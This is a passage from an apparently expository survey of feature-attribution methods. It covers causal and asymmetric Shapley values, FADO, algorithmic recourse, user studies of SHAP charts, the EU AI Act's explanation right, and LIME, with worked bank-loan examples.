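When $X_1$ and $X_2$ share a hidden common cause, the asymmetric version gives half the credit to $x_1$, although changing $X_1$ would affect neither $X_2$ nor the output. This happens because the method conditions on the known features instead of intervening on them. Heskes and colleagues point out that combining the restricted orders with interventions removes this error.

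Restricting the orders causes another problem, which using interventions doesn't fix. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets ¼. If a user declares that the first coin comes causally before the second, with an effect of strength zero, the coins behave as before, but the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½ respectively. Causal Shapley values over all orders stay at ¼, because a link of zero strength doesn't change the result of any intervention.

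### Direct and indirect effects

The causal version also allows a user to divide a feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Let feature $i$ join the set $S$, and let $R$ be the features that are still missing afterwards. Heskes and colleagues write the change in the value function as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr] - v(S)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{v(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)\bigr]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

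The direct part enters the new value of $x_i$ but keeps the distribution of the missing features fixed. The indirect part then lets that distribution change in response to the new value.

The refused applicant earns 2,000 euros and repays 300. If income is set first, changing every customer's income to 2,000 would lower the average score from 81 to 50. Of this 31-point drop, 21 points come from entering the lower income with everyone's debts unchanged, and 10 come from the extra borrowing that follows. If debt is set first, it can no longer respond to income, so income's whole effect of −26 is direct. Averaged over the two orders, income's direct contribution is −23.5 and its indirect contribution is −5.

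| Version | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −23.5 | −17.5 |
| Conditional | −15.5 | −25.5 |
| Causal | −28.5 | −12.5 |
| Asymmetric | −31 | −10 |

Marginal values contain only direct effects. The causal version moves 5 points from debt to income because low incomes cause some of the low scores that go with heavy debts.

Heskes and colleagues also compared the methods on a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the weight to season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and people usually explain an event by comparing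 it with what is normal. This argument about human intuition can't be tested with the rental data, and they call for user studies.

### Giving credit to the links between features

Income affects the score through the bank's formula and through the applicant's debts, and a single number for income combines the two effects. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-SHAP, a method that attributes predictions to the edges of the causal graph instead. An edge intervention changes the value that one variable passes to another and leaves the remaining edges unchanged.

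At the bank, entering an income of 2,000 for everyone is an intervention on the edge from income to the score, and it lowers the score by 21 points on average, as before. An intervention on the edge from income to debt would instead set debts to what they would be if everyone earned 2,000, while the program still received the real incomes. The average score would fall from 81 to 74.

Sun and colleagues object to the asymmetric version because a cause is always added before its effects, so it gets no credit for what it does in combination with them. In the bank example, this leaves out the −26 points that income contributes once debt is known. They object to the causal version because it sets a feature to the applicant's value without first setting that feature's causes. Her repayments may be high partly because her income is low, so they see little sense in evaluating those repayments among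 customers with other incomes. They also argue that Shapley Flow, an earlier method that follows paths through the graph, assigns a separate contribution only to features that have no causes in the graph. It would therefore leave out the extra hundred euros that the applicant repays compared with most people on her income.

Sun and colleagues argue that DAG-SHAP is the only method that satisfies four properties: completeness, dependence on causal effects instead of correlations, credit for cooperation with a feature's effects, and credit only for what a feature itself adds. How much this favors DAG-SHAP depends on whether one accepts the properties. Their objection to the causal version, for instance, is an objection to the do-operator, which by definition sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. Someone who wants to know what paying off debts would do, with income unchanged, needs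 that operation. Sun and colleagues do say that they aim to explain single predictions, not to estimate effects in a population.

### Predicting effects from a table of data

All these methods explain a model's prediction. If the question is what would change the outcome itself, the model may be an unnecessary detour. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, drop it and ask the user for no graph either. Their program takes a table of features and outcomes and predicts, for every feature,

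$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}.$$

The features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. So $\tau_i$ is the average effect of moving a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

FADO is a neural network with 14 million parameters, trained on simulated data. At each training step, the training program drew random structural causal models from eleven families, including linear equations, polynomials, small neural networks and models with hidden confounders. It generated a table of 512 rows from each model and calculated the true effects from the equations or by simulating the interventions. The network received only the table and was trained to reduce the squared error of its predicted effects. After 150,000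 steps with eight tables each, FADO can process a new table in a single pass.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 200 new simulated models from each family. The correlation between predicted and true effects ranged from 0.74, for linear models with a hidden confounder, to 0.99. For comparison, they used each feature's simple correlation with the outcome as the prediction, which scored between 0.60 and 0.86. In a related test with eight settings, SHAP values scored between 0.34 and 0.64. The test models came from the same families as the training models, so these figures show how well FADO does when its training assumptions hold.

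### When the data cannot settle the direction

Hidden confounders can make an effect unidentifiable. An effect is identifiable if every causal model that the user considers possible and that would produce the observed distribution gives it the same value. Otherwise, even unlimited data can't determine the effect.

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $\tau = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. If $Y$ causes $X$, then $\tau = 0$, because changing an effect does nothing to its cause. Both models produce the same data. Training that minimises squared error pushes the network towards the average effect over all the models that could have produced the table $D$, weighted by how probable they are:

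$$\hat\tau(D) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(M) \mid D\bigr].$$

If the two directions were equally common in training, the prediction would be 0.6, which isn't the true effect under either direction. If four fifths of the training models had pointed from $X$ to $Y$, it would be 0.96. Adding rows to the table wouldn't bring either prediction closer to the true effect.

Better training wouldn't help either. A guess of $g$ has a squared error of $(1.2 - g)^2$ in one case and $g^2$ in the other. The worst-case error is smallest at $g = 0.6$, where both are 0.36. Flaxman and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for any method that uses only observational data. To do better, a user has to add assumptions, intervene, or decline to answer.

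The data sometimes reveal the causal direction. If the relation is linear and the noise isn't normal, regressing the cause on the effect leaves errors that depend on the predictor. In simulations with five features and linear equations, FADO's correlation with the true effects was 0.98 with non-normal noise and 0.79 with normal noise. For LiNGAM, an algorithm designed for non-normal noise, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.39.

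The uncertainty estimates don't reliably reveal the problem. Flaxman and colleagues computed intervals by resampling the rows of each table. In linear simulations where the effects weren't identifiable, the 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 25% of the features that were causes. Resampling shows how much the prediction would vary with other rows from the same source, but those rows would contain the same ambiguity. Wider intervals did tend to go with larger errors, so they have some use as a warning.

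FADO also failed on real data from a marketing experiment in which a retailer e-mailed randomly chosen customers. The outcome was whether a customer visited the website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing the outcome plus noise. Changing that column could not cause a visit, yet FADO gave it an effect of +1.03. It gave the e-mail an effect of −0.01, while the measured effect was +0.22. FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials without such misleading columns, where its estimates of the treatment effects correlated 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.96 for CausalPFN, which is designed to estimate the effect of one chosen treatment. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and not for estimating the size of effects, but it also ranked the features wrongly on the marketing data.

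### Whether a user with a graph needs attributions

Most people who use SHAP don't have a causal graph of their features, and those who do can often compute the effect they are interested in without dividing credit among features. At the bank, setting everyone's income to 2,000 would lower the average score by 31 points, and a better-paid job would raise the applicant's score from 40 to 74. Her causal Shapley value of −28.5, however, is the mean of −31 and −26, and no single action would have that effect.

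Flaxman and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. In five families of simulations, they gave causal Shapley values the true causal model, but the values' correlation with the true effects was only 0.52 to 0.77. A related method called do-Shapley, which divides up effects on the outcome instead of on a model's prediction, had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Anyone with the true causal model could have calculated the effects directly, for a correlation of 1. The comparison puts causal Shapley values at a disadvantage because they are meant to explain a prediction, so they correctly give credit to any consequences of the outcome that the model uses.

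A user who lacks the full causal graph may need only part of it. For the bike rentals, Heskes and colleagues assumed that the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather, but made no assumption about how temperature, wind and humidity affect one another. When several features share a place in the order, the user has to decide whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. These assumptions require much less knowledge than a full graph, but they can still be wrong. A user who can't decide could calculate the values under each plausible structure and report the range. For the two-feature model, the causal version gives $x_1$ either 0 or ½, depending on the structure.

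Leaving out the graph doesn't avoid assumptions about the world either. Flaxman and colleagues note that a user who reads marginal values as the results of real interventions has assumed a graph with no arrows between the features, which is often the least plausible graph.

The other half of the objection, that effects make credit unnecessary, does not hold for questions about who or what was responsible for a particular outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without looking. Alice, who has a bad credit score, applies for a loan and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her. If her score had been good, the bank would have refused her without looking at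 it. Each change alone therefore has zero effect on the outcome, yet most people would say that she was refused because she is a woman.

SHAP doesn't give that answer either. Suppose half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and sex and credit are independent, so a quarter of applicants get a loan. Knowing either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad lowers her chance to zero, so the Shapley value of each is −⅛. The rule "lend to men with good credit" treats its two conditions alike, and the function doesn't include the order in which the bank checks them.

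Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causality handle such cases by holding some facts fixed. Alice never failed a credit check, because she never had one. Holding that fact fixed, she would have got the loan if she had been a man, so her gender was a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues compute a graded score by averaging over many choices of which facts to hold fixed. Without that step, their method would also rank her credit above her gender.

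This is a good reason to want more than a list of effects, but it gives little support to Shapley values, which get Alice's case wrong. Going beyond effects also requires even more causal knowledge, which is already scarce. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that their score needs a fitted causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, which is more than a graph and observational data. People should compute the effect of an action when deciding whether to take it, but to assign responsibility they need to know how the process ran in that case.

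### The claim that explanation is causality in disguise

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that all of explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Karimi thinks that a true explanation exists, in the form of the structural causal model of the system in question, and that researchers have made too little effort to find it. Many researchers instead blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a true explanation against which to check the others.

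He sorts the questions people ask into three pairs:

- About the data: what explains their distribution, and what underlying factors generate them?
- About the model: how does it turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- About a decision: why did the model make it, and why would it have been different for another input?

An answer counts as accurate and complete if it matches exactly what the true structural causal model implies. Karimi then states two theorems. The first is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions if it has no loops and no unmeasured confounders. This follows because a structural causal model determines every probability, every result of an intervention and every counterfactual. The second is that the true model is also necessary, meaning that a causal model with a wrong equation or a wrong noise distribution gives a wrong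 answer to at least one of the six questions.

The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models have different answers to at least one of the six questions. Since a correct answer is defined as the true model's answer, the theorem follows directly. Karimi denies that this makes the argument circular. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers almost never have but use as a standard for real ones. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a critic who doubts that every good explanation is causal would reject the definition, and the theorems give her no further reason to accept it.

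The necessity result also applies to the six questions together, so a user with one question may need far less. In the proof, Karimi warns that confounding can distort an estimate of how outputs depend on inputs. That risk applies to someone who has only records of the bank's past decisions, but not to someone who can run its program.

Karimi partly allows for this elsewhere in the paper, where he assigns questions about the model to a causal model of its computation, with the layers and outputs as variables. If a program's code is available, nobody has to discover that causal model, because the code already specifies it. But a large network has billions of parts, so Karimi concludes that people need a smaller causal model with variables they can understand. He also says that no one choice of variables is correct for every purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single true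 model.

He accepts that he is replacing one hard problem with another. Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually assume no hidden common causes, need very large samples when there are many variables, and often can't choose between several graphs that fit the data equally well. He also discusses the view that structural causal models are the wrong tool for human explanations, because people think in terms of objects and forces and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there.

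Flaxman and colleagues describe a 2026 technical report by Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim that reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no method can meet all of the report's requirements for an explanation without causal assumptions. As with Karimi's theorems, how much this matters to a user depends on whether her question calls for all the requirements. Karimi's own position is more modest than his paper's title and much easier to defend. He grants that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do.

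## How people read attributions and what they can act on

Most people who receive an attribution see a chart with one bar per feature, and often have received a decision they would like to change. They have no causal graph and have never heard of a value function. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what such readers infer from the chart. They interviewed nine people who had once applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. The participants saw explanations of the score of 31 that a neural network gave Alex, an applicant for a higher card limit.

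The participants saw only the SHAP values and answered four questions. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? Had a particular value raised or lowered the score? Would the score rise or fall if that value increased? What could Alex change to get a score of 50? SHAP values are enough to answer the first two questions, and the participants generally got these right. They aren't enough to answer the other two, but the participants rarely said so. Four of the nine (P1, P2, P4 and P9) assumed that the sign and size of a feature's contribution showed how changing the feature would affect the score. P1 reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".

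The refused applicant from the earlier sections has marginal Shapley values of −23.5 for income and −17.5 for debt, so she would increase both if she followed P1. Every extra hundred euros of repayments would then lower her score by 10 points. Both values are negative, but her income counts against her because it is low and her debt because it is high.

People misread other kinds of explanation too. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reach the target score, but seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in it were the most important ones for the current score. All nine ranked features by the steepness of curves showing how Alex's score would change with each feature. Putting the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to settle on a favourite explanation and treat any agreement with the others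 as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why their first inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built an assistant that first explains why the chart on the screen can't answer the user's question and then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. About half saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw the curves. For each chart type, one group got the chart with a short note on what it shows, another could also ask a version of the assistant that only explained the chart's limits, and a third had the full assistant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

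| Group | SHAP chart, answerable questions | SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits explained | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full assistant | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, so the participants had not just learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. Part of the gain may come from practice, since the groups with an assistant spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The test also followed immediately, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts. Even with the full assistant, people got about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts wrong.

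Training in the field doesn't seem to prevent such errors. Sarpong and Commey call mistaking attributions for causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, that researchers rarely state these assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even less often. Their account is consistent with what Ragodos and colleagues found in business research.

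### Whether "because" or "if" helps more

An earlier experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), compared counterfactual and causal explanations. It asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive, using five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, sex, and whether the stomach is full or empty. In a training phase of 40 cases, participants guessed, saw the right answer and read a sentence about it. One group read counterfactual sentences, such as one saying that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read causal sentences, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

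Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in 40. Practice improved predictions when the question was about sex or stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not when it was about units, weight or time.

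People's opinions of the explanations did not match how accurately they made predictions. The causal group predicted about as well as the counterfactual group, but its ratings for satisfaction and trust were significantly lower and were the lowest of any group. Warren and colleagues note that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it. They also cite a review which found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

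These causal sentences named one cause and no alternative, so the experiment shows little about how people would use a full causal account. It suggests that readers benefit slightly from seeing what would have changed the decision. Many of them want to know this anyway. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studied what 32 lay participants needed from explanations for several purposes, including improving the predicted outcome. When users of the 2026 assistants asked questions that a SHAP chart couldn't answer, they most often asked what to change.

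### What it takes to turn a refusal around

Recourse is action by which a person could turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate it with a bank that lends when

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000.$$

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their salary to five times their savings, and refuses anyone who scores below 225,000. An applicant who earns 75,000 dollars and has 25,000 in savings scores 200,000, so the bank refuses her. A counterfactual explanation could suggest a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

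But suppose that people in her position save 30% of what they earn:

$$\text{savings} := 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U.$$

Her $U$ is 2,500. A raise would also increase her savings, so each extra dollar of salary adds $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ to the total. She is 25,000 short, so a raise of 10,000 is enough.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
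| Salary entry alone | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Savings entry alone | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Actual raise, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Attributions would not have helped her find any of these options. In the paper's simulated population, the average salary is 100,000 and the average savings are 30,000. Her marginal Shapley values are therefore $75{,}000 - 100{,}000 = -25{,}000$ for salary and $5 \times (25{,}000 - 30{,}000) = -25{,}000$ for savings. The two values are equal, even though a raise increases her savings and extra savings don't affect her salary.

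Ignoring causal links between features can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine a model that advises farmers to move a rice paddy uphill for a better yield. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by one degree, the colder air may cancel the gain. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the state it describes only if those features affect no other feature. Otherwise, a person has to hold the affected features in place, which may be difficult or impossible. They may also be unable to change a feature directly. People can't set their own credit score, for example, but it may change when their salary or savings do.

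One alternative to counterfactual explanations searches for the smallest set of changes a person could make to get a different decision, and works out their consequences with Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. In a test on German credit data, the nearest counterfactual explanation for a 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years, while this method recommended waiting one year and asking for a loan smaller by 800. The test also covered 50 people with unfavourable decisions. With a logistic regression, the advice from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more change than the method's recommendations, and with a decision tree it required 65% more. Change was measured as the total across features, relative to each feature's range.

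These reductions in effort depend on the accuracy of the causal model behind them. Karimi and colleagues assumed a graph for the credit data and fitted its equations by linear regression, and nobody tested the advice by acting on it. Even the loan example depends on how one reads its equation. If bank savings build up over time, as they usually do, someone who puts aside 30% of a 75,000 salary adds 22,500 a year and would have the missing 5,000 in under three months without a raise.

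### Why good advice cannot always change smoothly

Two applicants with almost the same data should presumably get almost the same explanation, a property researchers call robustness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that robustness can be incompatible with recourse.

They ask little of an attribution. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever the user could get what she wants by changing her features by a distance of at most $\delta$, the attribution points towards a change that would achieve it:

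$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \qquad \alpha > 0, \quad \|y - x\| \le \delta, \quad u(x, y) \ge \tau.$$

Here $y$ is the user's new position, $u(x, y)$ measures how useful the move is to her, and $\tau$ is the usefulness she requires. The length of the attribution doesn't matter. Robustness means $\phi$ is continuous, so a sufficiently small change in $x$ changes it only slightly. According to the theorem, if $u$ depends only on the model's outputs, then apart from trivial cases there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

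The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why a continuous attribution can't always tell a user which way to move. Suppose she wants to raise the output by at least 2 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Moving left works if she starts at 0.5 or below, and moving right works if she starts at −0.5 or above. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.5, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.5, where only moving right works. Because it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere from −0.5 to 0.5. A user at that point gets no direction from the attribution, even though she could reach her goal by moving either way.

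Such situations can arise with an ordinary model. In an example from the paper, inspired by one author's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, a program accepts a portrait if the person and background differ enough in average brightness, measured by the squared difference. When the two are equally bright, the user can fix the picture by making the background lighter or darker, but the gradient is zero at every pixel. For one rejected portrait, gradient methods returned a blank map. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, but brightening the whole picture would not change the contrast.

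Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only complete and linear methods, whereas this one covers every way of assigning numbers to features. It also covers counterfactual explanations, if we treat the suggested change as an attribution. These explanations always provide recourse when it is available, so they can change abruptly when the input changes only slightly.

Some models avoid the problem. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest accepted case is both robust and recourse sensitive if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted cases contains only accepted cases. The salary and savings rule meets this condition because a straight line separates its refusals from its approvals. Fokkema and colleagues expect most models in practice, including neural networks and decision trees, to fail the condition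 somewhere.

When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. A jump in the advice need not harm anyone, since applicants on either side of it can both get advice that works. But it is a nuisance for someone who starts to follow the advice, applies again with slightly different data and gets the opposite advice. They find it more appealing to remedy this by giving people a set of options. The photo program could then say that the background should be either lighter or darker, which a single list of numbers, one per feature, cannot express.

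### Changing the decision and changing the outcome

A person can sometimes change a decision without changing what the decision is meant to assess. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as a way to increase a bank balance. If the applicant in their example borrows $5,000, her savings reach $30,000 and the bank lends to her, but she also owes $5,000 more. Their method would allow this because it requires only that the model's output change.

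The difference is easiest to see at the bank that lends at a score of 55. Assume again that the chance of default is $5 + 10D$ percent, where $D$ is monthly repayments in hundreds of euros. The refused applicant repays 300 euros a month and needs to get this down to 150. She could pay off half of what she owes, or she could put half of her loans in her brother's name and go on paying them herself.

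| Action | Repayments on the form | Score | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 euros | 40 | 35% |
| Pays off half | 150 euros | 55 | 20% |
| Moves half to her brother's name | 150 euros | 55 | 35% |

The program can't distinguish the last two cases, and neither can any explanation computed from it. To know that only the first action helps, one has to know that actual repayments, not entries on a form, cause defaults.

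An applicant may care only about getting the loan, but the bank also cares whether its advice makes her more likely to repay. If many customers shift their debts to relatives, the application form stops predicting who will default. The bank will eventually change the model, and the advice will no longer help new applicants. To recommend only real improvements, the bank needs a causal model of default as well as one of the features. Some real improvements don't change the decision, for instance when a customer becomes more reliable in a way the bank doesn't record.

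### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. As Günther and colleagues summarise it, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand that the organisation using the system, such as a bank, clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

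Under the Act as amended in 2026, the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 apply to stand-alone Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those articles, so this date alone does not determine when a refused applicant can first invoke her right under that article. The General Data Protection Regulation separately requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions, for which Günther and colleagues cite the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

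Explaining the main elements of a decision is a separate task from advising someone how to get a different one. On a narrow reading of Article 86, a bank could comply by telling the applicant that a program scored her and that her income and repayments were the main reasons. She would still not know that 150 euros is the figure to aim for. Attributions seem to fit this reading well because they name and rank features, but even a list of main reasons depends on a technical choice she never sees, since income ranks first under marginal values and debt ranks first under conditional ones.

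Article 13 covers an earlier step, when a company supplies a system to the organisation that will use it. The supplier must make a high-risk system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions with the information needed to do so.

### Explanation cards and checklists

Günther and colleagues propose that suppliers attach an explanation card to each explanation, stating in plain words what the reader may and may not conclude. They start with the assumptions people are likely to make. For example, a woman of 32 with 4,000 dollars in her account is told that she would get a loan if she had 14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that 15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that similar people would get similar advice. A complicated model can violate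 all of these assumptions, and she has no way to find out.

The supplier prepares the advice card because it can run the model. On one sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to put 100 marks into a savings account. The advice also holds for any larger amount, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans don't affect it, but a new job or another dependant might. The condition about the checking account is useful because few people would guess that opening one could undo the advice.

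The card for SHAP is more technical and is meant for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and sees a plot of SHAP values that rise with age. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples the model would predict a lower risk, because the SHAP values of other features also change when someone enters a higher age. To detect such cases, the supplier takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age entered for each, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as a band around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction only if the band is narrow.

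This card is reliable because it is based on direct testing of the model, which a patient or loan applicant usually can't do. Once the supplier has done that testing, it could show the doctor the curve for her own patient and leave out the SHAP values. The cards also describe only changes to the model's inputs. The applicant who needed 225,000 points could learn from a card that her approval depends on savings as well as salary, but not that a raise of 10,000 would increase her savings enough.

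Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work. The nearest evidence is the online experiment with the SHAP charts, where explaining the limits helped people recognise questions the charts could not answer, and adding an explanation that did answer the question helped them further. This favours cards that supply the missing information over cards that only warn. However, the assistant in that experiment explained a limit when it was relevant to a user's question. Xuan and colleagues chose this design because a full list of limits would leave readers to work out which ones applied to them. Whoever writes a printed card has to anticipate readers' questions, and suppliers with erratic models have little reason to disclose how narrow the valid conclusions are.

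Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for researchers whose papers use attributions, so that they state the choices behind their numbers: the value function, the reference input, the integration path, the way of perturbing inputs and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader who knows the choices behind each explanation can at least see why the explanations differ.

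A checklist would have settled whether "SHAP value" in a given paper means the marginal or the conditional version. It would do less to prevent causal misreadings. Researchers could report every choice correctly and still advise policymakers to increase a feature because its attribution is positive. To avoid that, they would also have to state which interventions their numbers describe and under what assumptions about the world.

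## Explaining a model through a simpler one

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate a complicated one and then interprets in its place. A global surrogate covers the complicated model's whole range of inputs. For instance, an auditor might collect thousands of a bank's decisions and fit one small decision tree to all of them. A local surrogate covers only inputs similar to a particular one, such as a refused customer's application.

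The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

### How LIME works

LIME needs a description of the input in parts that a reader can understand, even if the model itself uses something else. The parts of a text are its words, the parts of a photograph are patches of similar pixels, and the parts of a loan application can be the fields of the form. The method then has five steps:

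1. Make many copies of the input and switch off a random selection of parts in each. This means deleting a word, greying out a patch, or replacing a field's value with a random or reference value.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most $K$ parts.
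5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the model $g$ in a class $G$ of simple models that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is a copy, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros showing which parts are on. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and for a linear model it limits the number of coefficients to $K$. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would take too long, so the software picks them with a standard shortcut called the Lasso and then calculates their coefficients by least squares.

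The refused applicant from the earlier sections earns 2,000 euros, repays 300 and scores 40. Switching a field off means replacing her value with that of the typical customer, who scores 82. Two fields can be on or off in only four combinations, which give four copies of her, so LIME doesn't need to sample. Let the squared distance be the number of fields switched off, and let $\sigma$ be 1.

| Fields switched on | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
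|---|---|---|---|
| both | 40 | 1 | 40.3 |
| income | 60 | 0.37 | 59.2 |
| debt | 66 | 0.37 | 65.2 |
| none | 82 | 0.14 | 84.1 |

The surrogate is $84.1 - 24.9\,z'_I - 18.9\,z'_D$, so LIME attributes −24.9 to income and −18.9 to debt. A very large $\sigma$ would weight all four copies equally and give −24 and −18, which are also the Shapley values when there are two features. A very small $\sigma$ would give −26 and −20, the effects of switching each field while the other keeps the applicant's value. The coefficients generally don't add up to the difference of −42, so LIME lacks completeness.

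Explanations of this kind can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's highlighted patches for the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

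Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using no more than ten words per review. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME works on models with few features, but it gives little indication of how LIME performs on large networks, where nobody knows which features the model uses.

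### The width of the neighbourhood

The neighbourhood has no natural size, so someone has to choose $\sigma$, and the choice can reverse the sign of an explanation. Take the function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ and explain its output at $x = 0$. Draw samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, which is equivalent to spreading samples evenly and weighting them with LIME's formula for $\sigma = s\sqrt{2}$. The best-fitting line has the slope

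$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4] - \mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1.$$

The table also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the line reproduces.

| $s$ | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | +11 | 0.56 |

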